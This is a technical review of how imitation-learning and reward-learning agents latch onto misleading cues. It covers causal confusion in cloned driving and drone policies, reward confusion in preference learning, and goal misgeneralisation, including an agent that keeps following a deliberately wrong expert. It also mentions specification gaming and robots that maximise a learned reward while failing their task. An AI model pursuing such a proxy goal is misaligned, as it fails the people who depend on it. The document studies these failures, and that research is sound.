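# Misleading cues in imitation and reward learning, and what agents do when the expert is wrong

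## Imitation, reward and misleading cues

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses one action after another, for example to steer a car or play a video game. Engineers rarely write out its behaviour by hand. They give it examples of the task done well, or a numerical reward for doing it well, and a training procedure adjusts the program to match the examples or earn more reward.

An agent can behave correctly in training for the wrong reason. If the coin in a platform game is always at the far end of the level, an agent that runs to the end collects as many coins as one that goes for coins, and nobody notices the difference until a level has its coin somewhere else. The intended behaviour, which is what the designers wanted, is collecting coins. The end of the level is a misleading cue, which much of the literature calls a "spurious feature". A misleading cue is something in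 the input that goes with the right action or reward in training but does not determine it, so the link can break later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several such cases. In one, a DeepMind agent had learned to find rewards by following an expert, and it kept following when the researchers replaced the expert with a program that always went wrong.

### Policies and how they get their parameters

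Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and may return a reward. An episode runs from the start to the next reset. The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters θ, the numbers that its behaviour depends on.

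Behavioural cloning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, meaning a person or program whose behaviour is right for the task. While the expert performs the task, such as driving a simulated car with a joystick, the computer stores what the expert sees and does at each moment. The policy then learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw, just as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits the method to Pomerleau's 1989 work.

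The quantity that training minimises, the loss, takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose there are M recorded pairs of state and action. If the pairs are independent, the probability that the policy would have made every one of the expert's choices is the product of the M separate probabilities π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ), and good parameters are those that make this product large. Multiplying thousands of numbers below one is awkward on a computer, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the maximum where it was. Flipping the sign and dividing by M gives something to minimise:

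L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

This is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. A pair to which the policy gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost a lot. (Independence is a convenient fiction, since two consecutive moments of one drive are hardly independent. Santana notes that training on small shuffled batches makes the correlations matter less.)

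The formula contains the expert's action but not the expert's reason for it, so any feature of the observation that helps predict the action will lower the loss, whether or not the expert paid attention to it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists "what should we learn to imitate?" among the basic design questions, because demonstrations carry a lot of information unrelated to the task.

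More data of the same sort does help in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, if the learner can represent the expert's policy, a distance between the clone's runs and the expert's runs in that environment shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of demonstrations. The proof doesn't cover cases where a cue that was reliable there stops being reliable.

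Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no recordings. The agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Since nobody shows it the right action, it has to explore. The reward is a single number, so it gives the agent evidence that a stretch of behaviour went well but doesn't identify which part of the scene made it go well.

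Imitation learning needs an expert's action for each state, and reinforcement learning needs a reward function, either of which can be hard to supply. Reward learning infers the reward function from human choices or demonstrations, then optimises it. When the evidence is demonstrations, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Gammelli and colleagues motivate the approach by noting that people find it difficult to express their preferences as a formula, and that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen formula in ways they never wanted. But the inference gives misleading cues another way to affect the agent, because the learned reward function may itself reward the cue.

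### Two processes called imitation

The word "imitation" covers two different things, and the DeepMind agent is baffling until one separates them.

In imitation learning, a policy gets its parameters by copying an expert. Behavioural cloning is the clearest example. After training, the policy no longer uses the recordings of the expert, and it may run entirely in settings where no expert is present.

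An agent can also copy within an episode, after training has finished, by watching a nearby agent and doing what it does. The copying agent's parameters stay fixed, and only its observations and any memory the network keeps of them change. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for robots in general, between training, which updates the model's parameters, and execution, when a new observation can change the next action without changing the parameters.

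The agent in the anti-expert test imitates only in this within-episode way. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained it by RL on its own reward, with no recorded human demonstrations. The agent gained a point for entering coloured spheres in the right order and lost one for entering a wrong sphere. It could not see the right order, but a scripted bot programmed with the order was often walking round in front of it. Following the bot earned the agent points, so RL strengthened the habit. As Shah and colleagues point out, there was no explicit reward for following. An extra training objective had the agent predict the bot's position, but did not reward following it.

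In imitation learning, bad demonstrations corrupt the training data, and the policy learns to reproduce them. If the policy encounters a bad demonstrator only after training, the demonstrator is part of what the policy observes and may be a misleading cue. The tester then wants to know whether the policy responds to it sensibly.

### Why the training score cannot settle the matter

A misleading cue does harm only when a distribution shift breaks the link between the cue and the correct behaviour. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. Sometimes the world changes, and sometimes the agent causes the shift itself. If a driving agent cloned from an expert drifts slightly towards the kerb, it gets a view the expert never had, steers worse, and drifts further. Roboticists call this covariate shift.

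It can ruin a policy that relies on no misleading cue. A network that is too small or a human demonstrator who oversteers can do the same, and Santana lists these among the reasons clones stray from their experts. Poor performance in a new place is therefore only weak evidence that a policy relies on a misleading cue, and showing that it does requires evidence about the particular cue.

Shah and colleagues describe the underlying situation with two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂. Both produce policies that score well on the training data, but the policies behave differently on later data, and one of them may do very badly. Since the training score doesn't favour either setting, which one training arrives at depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. It also depends on chance, including the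 parameters' random starting values.

A toy example has both. A classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, and x₂ is +1 for snow and −1 for bare ground. It should output x₁. In the training pictures, wolves always stand on snow and huskies never do, so x₁ = x₂ in every picture and any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. These include (1, 0), which detects wolves, and (0, 1), which detects snow.

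Gradient descent, the usual way of training, changes each weight in proportion to its input. Here the training inputs are equal, so both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value. For a husky on snow, the output is w₂ − w₁, so whether the classifier calls it a husky or a wolf depends only on the random start.

Inductive bias matters when the cue is easier to learn than the animal. Suppose the snow fills most of the picture, so that x₂ is +3 or −3 instead of +1 or −1. Starting from zero, w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁, and training stops at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, which fits every training picture. The husky on snow now scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the model classifies it as a wolf with fairly high confidence. Further training on the same pictures would change nothing, because the error is already zero.

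Real networks are far more complicated than a model with two weights, and we usually can't do this calculation for them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account predicts only that both solutions are possible, not which one training will produce.

### The classifier that detected snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

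Researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether people would notice. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but a husky on snow was labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow was labelled "husky". Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from a method called LIME, which marked the parts of each image that had most influenced the answer. After that, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, as the paper admits, but more than a third of these trained students had initially trusted the classifier despite seeing both of its revealing mistakes.

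*LIMEtree* (2020) has since cast some doubt on the explanations themselves. LIME works by covering parts of a picture and measuring how the prediction changes, and the paper found that the result depends on the colour of the cover. If a patch of snow is replaced with its own average colour, the off-white patch still looks like snow. The paper therefore argues that snow may have mattered less in the well-known husky picture than the explanation suggested. This re-examination apparently used a different classifier, one with many breeds to choose from, and it concerns the explanation of a single image. It does not affect the pattern across the 60 further photographs, which is better evidence because it shows that the classifier's answer follows the snow when the snow and the wolf do not appear together.

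The same paper also describes a classifier that, unlike this one, the experimenters did not rig. They trained a text classifier to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christianity newsgroup. They then trained a copy on a cleaned version of the data, with many of the author names, header lines and similar giveaways removed by hand. On unseen posts from the same newsgroups, the original scored 94.0% and the copy 88.6%. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the copy 69.0%. Anyone choosing between them by the usual test score would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Holding back some data for testing does not protect against a misleading cue if the held-back data contain it too.

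### Experts, anti-experts and the order of work

With photographs, the separating test is easy to imagine: find a husky on snow. When the suspected cue is another agent's behaviour, the tester needs an agent that behaves wrongly. An anti-expert is a demonstrator that always makes a wrong choice, put in the expert's place as a test. A demonstrator that moved at random would serve less well, because it would be right now and then, and on those occasions following it and doing the task would look the same. (Work on text generation, such as *DExperts* (2021), uses "anti-expert" differently, for a model of unwanted text whose preferences the system subtracts when it picks the next word.)

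The steps for finding and removing a misleading cue are much the same for any training method. Before testing, designers work out what other behaviour would have done as well in training as the intended one. In the coin game, that is running to the end of the level; for the DeepMind agent, it is staying close to the bot. They then test the agent where the cue and the intended behaviour call for different actions. They need to check whether the policy competently follows the cue or just stops acting competently in an unfamiliar situation, which is a different fault. If the cue is to blame, they change the training so that relying on it no longer succeeds, and test again. The new test should include situations that the new training did not, because a classifier that has stopped relying on snow may have started relying on pine trees.

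## How a policy cloned from demonstrations picks the wrong cue

Recordings of an expert at work also show the results of the expert's actions, and a policy cloned from them can learn to use those results as cues for the same actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave the first systematic account of this problem. It opens with a thought experiment in which two neural networks of the same design learn to drive from the same demonstrations, in a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the human driver closely in training, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

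Once that network is driving, the car doesn't stop when a pedestrian steps into the road, because the network brakes only when the light is on, and braking is what turns the light on.

The brake light is a misleading cue, and relying on it is an example of causal confusion, in which a cloned policy bases its actions on something that correlates with the expert's action but doesn't cause it. (The body of the paper calls this "causal misidentification".) Since the light shows little more than the driver's previous action, this is also an example of the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats the previous action instead of responding to the scene. Covering the dashboard helps only if nothing else in the input reveals the previous action, but the car's speed or a few past video frames can reveal it.

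### What causes what

Consider two consecutive frames of a recording. In the first, the driver sees a pedestrian and presses the brake. In the second, the pedestrian is still there, the light is on and the driver is still braking. The pedestrian causes the braking in both frames, and the braking in the first frame turns on the light. The light does not cause the braking in the second frame, because the driver isn't looking at it. With arrows running from cause to effect, the light and the braking are connected like this:

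light now ← braking before ← pedestrian before → pedestrian now → braking now

De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action together as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even when neither causes the other. This confounder influences every part of the present observation. Only some parts affect what the expert does next, but the rest, which the paper calls "nuisance variables", can also predict the expert's action because both trace back to the previous state and action.

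A cue can predict an action much more strongly than it causes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver brakes in 20% of frames, starts braking in 1% and stops in 1%. The light is on in each frame that follows a braking frame, which is 20 frames out of 100, and the driver is still braking in 19 of those, so P(brake | light on) = 0.95. If a mechanic wires the light to stay on, the driver still brakes for pedestrians in 20% of frames, so P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.20. The "do" means that somebody sets the light instead of observing it.

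Supervised learning estimates the first of these quantities. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places it at the level of association, below the level needed to answer questions about the effects of actions. Once the clone is driving, its own actions control the light, so the 0.95 it learned from the expert's driving no longer holds.

Even a cleverer analysis of the same recordings may not reveal that the light is the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, a simple control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The two variables that the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about its action. The previous action, which the expert did not use, carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the real causes. A standard method of causal discovery measures how much information each variable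 adds once the previous state and action are known. On this measure the three figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the method would have identified none of the variables as a cause of the expert's action. The car's present position adds nothing because it follows exactly from the previous state and action. Much of what a driver sees is nearly as predictable from one frame to the next.

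### Why copying beats reading the road

The data therefore don't rule out the wrong cue, and they can even favour it. Suppose braking starts or stops in 2% of frames (the numbers are again illustrative). A policy that repeats the last action is right 98% of the time, while one that reads the road and misjudges it in 5% of frames is right 95% of the time. Cloning minimises the average negative log-likelihood. If each policy's confidence matches its accuracy, this loss is about 0.10 for the copier and 0.20 for the road reader, so training favours the copier.

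A policy that uses both the previous action and its reading of the road still repeats the previous action. The road reading correctly indicates a change of action in 1.9% of frames (95% of 2%) and wrongly indicates one in 4.9% (5% of 98%). When it indicates a change, a change is right only 28% of the time, so a policy that takes the most probable action keeps repeating the last one. The policy follows the road reading only if the reading's error rate is below 2%, the rate at which the expert changes action. Recording at a higher frame rate lowers that threshold, because with three times as many frames of the same drive, the expert changes action in only 0.67% of them.

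In the recordings, the previous action is always the expert's, so the policy is given the correct action from one frame earlier. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so it sets off with the brake released and never starts to brake. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) describe the reverse, an "inertia problem" in which a cloned car stops, for instance at a traffic light, and then often stays there.

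More recordings of the same kind leave all these percentages where they are. The point holds for other hidden causes as well, as Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show with airline tickets. An expert chooses a profit margin, but the price that goes into the records also includes operating costs that the expert did not know when choosing. If high costs tend to last, earlier prices help to predict the cost part of today's price. A policy cloned on that history therefore learns

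(average recorded action given the history) = (average expert choice given the history) + (average noise given the history)

and the last term doesn't shrink as the data grow. The clone treats the noise as part of the expert's judgement.

### More information, worse performance

To test the brake-light story, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in five standard tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. They also trained a second policy with the same network and demonstrations but without the previous action. The demonstrations came from agents they had trained by RL.

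Both policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When they played, the policy with more information either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the held-out expert actions better than the other policy but earned less reward.

The added number was artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also point to a more natural case, an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's own recent path and another did not. The policy with the path predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Better prediction also came with worse driving in the controlled tests. Still,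 the spread around these averages is wide, and this comparison alone doesn't prove that the policy was copying.

As an easy first check, a tester can remove an input. If offline prediction gets worse but behaviour improves, that input probably carried a misleading cue.

### Looking for the expert's reasons

Recordings cannot identify what the expert responded to, so identifying it requires another source of information. De Haan and colleagues first train one network to represent many policies. If the observation has n variables, and each either influences the expert or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, each a list of the variables that matter. During training, they repeatedly draw a random list G, set every variable not on it to zero, and give the network the list as an input. The network learns to predict the expert's action as well as it can from the variables that remain. Choosing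 a list after training therefore selects a policy.

The second stage chooses the list, in one of two ways:

- In policy execution, the computer draws a list, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward. Lists that earn more become more likely in later draws.
- In expert queries, it runs the mixture of policies and finds the states where policies with different lists disagree most. An expert gives the right action in those states, and lists that agree with the expert become more likely.

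With 30 variables there are about a billion possible graphs, and Samsami and colleagues object that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. That is true of the number of graphs but less so of the search, which doesn't try them one by one. It uses linear regression to fit one weight per variable, so it has 30 weights to estimate. This assumes that the variables' contributions add up, which could fail if two of them are useful only together.

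On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution found the right variables and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Raw images don't come with a list of variables, so for the Atari games a separate network first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. From that lower baseline, the search undid the damage from the added number on Pong and UpNDown and reduced it on Enduro. Expert queries helped on the two simpler tasks but failed on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the expert in a handful of states is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays.

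The method also needs variables that each represent one thing. When the researchers scrambled the MountainCar variables so that every number mixed causes with the previous action, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. This is a serious limitation for using the method with camera images from a real road, and the researchers acknowledge that they validated it only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

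### DAgger, or asking about the clone's own mistakes

The best-known alternative is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It starts with an ordinary clone and lets it act. An expert then gives the right action for each state the clone reached, and the clone is retrained on the old data plus these new pairs. The cycle can repeat many times.

DAgger was designed for covariate shift, but it also helps against copying the previous action. In the example of the car that never starts to brake, the expert labels frame after frame "brake" as the car rolls towards the pedestrian, while the previous action in each frame is "don't brake". Suppose the copier is wrong on 20 of 1,000 demonstration frames, and the clone's own driving adds 100 more such frames. The copier is now right on 980 of 1,100 frames, or 89%, so the policy that uses the road and has a 5% error rate has become the better predictor.

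In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, DAgger performed well despite the added cue, but it needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Their own query method did better with far fewer because it queried the expert only where the candidate policies disagreed. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by running it and adjusting it until its runs resemble the expert's. The extra cue made no significant difference to GAIL on Hopper, but GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes there and never beat chance on the Atari games.

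These methods all collect evidence that the original recordings lack, either by letting the policy act or by questioning the expert. Shao and colleagues note that many applications have no expert on call, and letting a half-trained driving policy discover its mistakes in traffic would be unsafe.

### A driving benchmark with other destinations

Later work has looked for copying in more realistic driving. Ordinary driving data reveal it poorly, because a car's path over the last second usually determines where it will go next. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) therefore gave the car new destinations in 3,888 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, producing about 9,096 test scenes. The car's history stays the same, but the right move may now be to turn left, turn right, change lane or go straight on.

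Zhou and colleagues tested MTR, a strong model for predicting how vehicles will move, as a cloned planner. In simulation it reached the destination in 51.0% of the original scenes and 20.6% of the new ones. The second figure understates MTR's ability because MTR proposes six paths and by default takes the one it rates most probable, whatever the destination. It would therefore fail many of the new scenes even if it interpreted the road perfectly. When they had it take the path nearest the destination instead, it completed 30.8% of the new scenes.

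They do not report results for that second version on the original scenes, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Turns are also rarer than straight driving in the training data and may be harder. The planner does poorly on the benchmark when history no longer determines the route, but it's unclear how much of this is due to copying and how much to lack of practice at turning.

Adding RL, with a reward for reaching the destination safely, raised completion on the new scenes to 49.6%, mostly because the share of cars that got stuck fell from 44.7% to 1.3%. But collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and departures from the road rose from 8.9% to 26.8%. Together, these increases offset more than half of the drop in stuck cars.

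### A drone that repeated its last command

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, November 2026) measures copying directly in a drone experiment. Lee trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor between waypoints in a forest, using about 5.5 million frames flown by an expert program that had information the drone's sensors do not provide. The policy's inputs were a colour and depth image, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, and readings of the drone's own motion, including the last velocity command sent to the flight controller.

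The clone's median error was 0.02 m/s on 5,000 expert frames held back from training. But it completed none of 60 missions in flight, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest.

Lee found the reason with a swap test. The test records the policy's command on an expert frame, replaces only one input with its value from a different frame, and measures how much the command changes. For comparison, the expert's commands in two such frames differ by a median of 1.13 m/s.

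Swapping the last command changed the clone's output by a median of 0.85 m/s. Swapping the image or the waypoint changed it by only 0.01 m/s, so the trees had almost no effect on how the policy flew through the forest. After the command swap, the output lay within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command in the frame that supplied the replacement, which confirms that the clone was copying the last command and not just sensitive to it. On the expert's flights, each command is within about 0.02 m/s of the previous one, so repeating the previous command gives a nearly perfect score.

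Lee tried the obvious fix of withholding the previous command. The new clone copied the drone's measured velocity instead, which carries nearly the same information, and it also completed no missions.

DAgger did somewhat better. A supervising program labelled the states the policy visited and took over the controls when a crash looked likely. The table gives the main results, including the median change in command after each swap on expert frames.

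| Policy in Lee | Last command swapped (m/s) | Measured velocity swapped (m/s) | Image swapped (m/s) | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0 of 60 |
| Clone without last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0 of 60 |
| One round of DAgger | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 38 of 180 |
| Two rounds of DAgger | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 23 of 180 |
| Three rounds, without last command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 24 of 180 |

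The first round of DAgger raised the completion rate from zero to 21.1%, and no later round improved on that. After that first round, the policy still copied the last command and ignored the image on expert frames. On frames from its own flights, it used the image at least sometimes. Swapping the image produced a median change of 0.17 m/s, and a change of at least 1.41 m/s in the most affected tenth of frames. DAgger seems to have taught the policy to use the image when it was in trouble and to keep copying the last command when the frames resembled the expert's flights.

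With both cues removed, the policy stopped copying and responded to the image and the waypoint, but it learned the task badly (last row of the table). Its median error on expert frames rose to 0.31 m/s, and it flew no better than the policy after two rounds, which still copied.

Part of the difficulty may come from the drone's camera, which covers only 73 degrees, rather than from copying. In 34% of the frames flown by the first DAgger policy, the expert's command pointed outside the camera's view or to a spot where the depth reading was invalid, compared with 3.7% on the expert's own flights. In those frames, the current image doesn't show why the expert's command is right, and relabelling can't add that information. Consistent with this, adding a safety program with a 15-second memory of nearby obstacles raised the first DAgger policy's completion rate to 52.2% without any retraining. That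 program did several other things too, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from memory.

The study is a company preprint, and all the flights took place in simulation. Lee trained each version only once, so the small differences between the DAgger versions could come from chance in training. The difference between 0.85 and 0.01 m/s is much harder to explain by chance.

### Policies that use too little of their history

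Some tasks require memory, so removing a policy's history isn't always a way to prevent copying. A robot that has to return a block to the tray it came from needs to remember which tray that was. Recent work on such tasks has found policies that rely too little on history.

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of cloned robot policy. A regression policy outputs a single action for each input. A diffusion policy refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions, so it can represent several good ways of doing the same thing. The researchers ran each policy and trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one. They did the same for the expert's demonstrations, then divided the network's error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means that the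 policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are, which suggests copying. A ratio below 1 means that the policy's actions depend less on the past than the expert's do.

On three simulated manipulation tasks, the ratio was above 1 for the regression policies and roughly 0.01 to 0.1 for the diffusion policies. Training the diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones brought their ratio close to the expert's and improved their success.

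However, the ratio doesn't show which input produced the behaviour it describes. A robot stuck in one position is perfectly predictable whatever the cause, and one that jitters is unpredictable even if its actions depend heavily on its past. The swap test avoids this weakness because it changes the input itself.

Some policies given a long history fail for reasons other than copying or forgetting. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies, varying the history length, dataset size, task and network design. Lifting a block worked at every history length they tried. When data were scarce, longer histories made policies worse at pushing a T-shaped block into place, but adding data reduced this effect. One common network design failed in many cases where another succeeded. They also had a robot push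 a block to the centre and then back to its starting position. The long-history policies that could push the block usually returned it to the correct side, so the weak ones mostly failed at pushing rather than remembering. The researchers suspect overfitting to a small dataset, and they note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. *BPP* (2026) gives a related explanation, that robot policies relying on history work out the state of the task correctly on the training histories but fail on the different histories they meet in use.

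Whether a policy copies its last action or neglects history may depend less on whether it uses regression or diffusion than on how easily it can read that action and how much else the task requires. The drone's policy generates actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, yet it copied almost completely. It received its last command as a plain number, nearly identical to the next correct answer. Copying is more likely when, as here, actions change slowly and the policy can read the previous one directly. Neglect of history is more likely when the useful information lies many images back and the demonstrations are few. This interpretation rests on a handful of studies with different robots and networks, and nobody has yet varied these conditions within a single experiment.

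For tasks that need memory, a tester has to check that history affects the action and that the effect is correct. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) proposes a version of the swap test that checks both. In one of its examples, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it. The tester prepares two histories, one for each tray, that lead to the same present scene, and queries the same trained policy once with each memory. A policy that ignores its memory gives the same action both times. If the actions differ, the tester checks each one against both histories to see whether the robot is heading for the tray the block came from.

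## How a reward learned from human choices picks the wrong cue

A reward function inferred from human choices can reward a misleading cue, and a policy trained on that function will then pursue the cue. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" and treats it as the reward-learning version of causal confusion in cloned policies.

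The evidence is usually a set of paired trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw and did over some stretch of time, with a label for the one the person preferred. The standard way to fit a reward to such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write as follows. Let r(A) be the sum of the rewards for all the steps of trajectory A, and r(B) the same for B. Then

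P(person prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that a person chooses B over A is a logistic function of the difference r(B) − r(A). If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If B's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if higher by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward function's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

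Since only differences in reward count, adding 10 to every trajectory's reward fits the choices equally well. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change which trajectory is best. Ambiguity becomes a problem when two reward functions agree on every pair in the data but disagree about a pair that comes up later.

### Booking a flight for Alice

Shah and colleagues give an example in which an assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past bookings. It assumes that she scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether any of the flying is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). Alice's true weights, in that order, are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes all three. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find [1, −5, 2], which would mean that she likes paying more and flying at night.

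The training data are two bookings with three flights each. The costs could be in hundreds of dollars.

| Booking | Flight | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −7 − 3 = −10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| 1 | Cost 4, one stop, night | −4 − 5 − 3 = −12 | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 |
| 1 | Cost 8, one stop, day | −8 − 5 = −13 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 2 | Cost 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −8 − 3 = −11 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
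| 2 | Cost 5, one stop, night | −5 − 5 − 3 = −13 | 5 − 5 + 2 = 2 |
| 2 | Cost 7, one stop, day | −7 − 5 = −12 | 7 − 5 = 2 |

In each of the two choices, the flight Alice chose must score at least as high as each of the two she turned down, which gives four constraints. Under the true weights they are −10 ≥ −12, −10 ≥ −13, −11 ≥ −13 and −11 ≥ −12. Under the learned weights they are 9 ≥ 1, 9 ≥ 3, 10 ≥ 2 and 10 ≥ 2. All eight inequalities hold, so either set of weights gives the assistant perfect training accuracy.

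In the test, the assistant books the worst flight. An invented list of three non-stop flights shows how this can happen. A day flight costing 4 has a true reward of −4, a night flight costing 6 has −9, and a night flight costing 9 has −12. Their learned rewards are 4, 8 and 11 respectively. This reverses the true ranking, so the assistant picks the night flight costing 9.

In both training bookings, Alice chose the only non-stop flight. A large negative weight on stops is enough to explain her choices, so the bookings barely constrain the weights on cost and night flying. High cost and night flying are misleading cues because she accepted them only to avoid a stop. The flights she chose cost 7.5 on average, compared with 6 for those she rejected, and both were at night, compared with half of the rejected ones.

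Fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula would not have prevented this error. Starting from zero, the first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the total difference between chosen and rejected flights over the four comparisons, which is +6 for cost, −4 for stops and +2 for night. The weights on cost and night therefore become positive, and further small steps on the same comparisons never make either negative. One more booking could correct this. If Alice chooses the cheap day flight over the expensive night flight from the invented list, the weights [1, −5, 2] no longer fit her choices.

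Alice's choices were all correct by her own preferences, but they fitted several sets of weights, including her true ones. More choices of the right kind could have singled out the true weights. A wrongly designed reward is a different fault, because the feedback itself is incorrect. If an engineer rewards a delivery robot for speed and forgets to penalise broken parcels, more feedback of the same kind would still reward only speed. Shah and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "specification gaming". But once the assistant has settled on the wrong weights, any policy that optimises them is optimising a wrong reward, just as if an engineer had designed it badly.

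### Robots that earned the learned reward and failed the task

Two bookings are very little data. Tien and colleagues used far more, with 52,326 comparisons on each of three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

To get trajectories of varying quality, they replaced anything from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. Pairing 324 trajectories in every possible way produced the 52,326 comparisons. A computer labelled each pair using the task's true reward, so there were no human errors in the data. They then fitted a small neural network to the comparisons and trained a policy by RL on the network's output. For reference, they trained a second policy directly on the true reward.

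In the last three columns, the first figure is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task in Tien and colleagues | Unseen comparisons ranked correctly | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
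| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one in all three tasks. Comparing these rewards helps diagnose the failure, because a policy can also fail when the learned reward is fine but RL doesn't find the good behaviour. That seems to have happened in a fourth task, HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward there was 816 for the good policy and 191 for the policy trained on that reward.

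The Reacher arm folded itself up and spun. In the training trajectories, fast joint rotation was very slightly correlated with high reward, so the arm got a large learned reward by spinning much faster than in any of them. In Feeding, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, and kept rewarding it after the spoon had passed the mouth and gone behind the person's head.

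Tien and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results:

- Removing the inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading cue came from the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward function needs.
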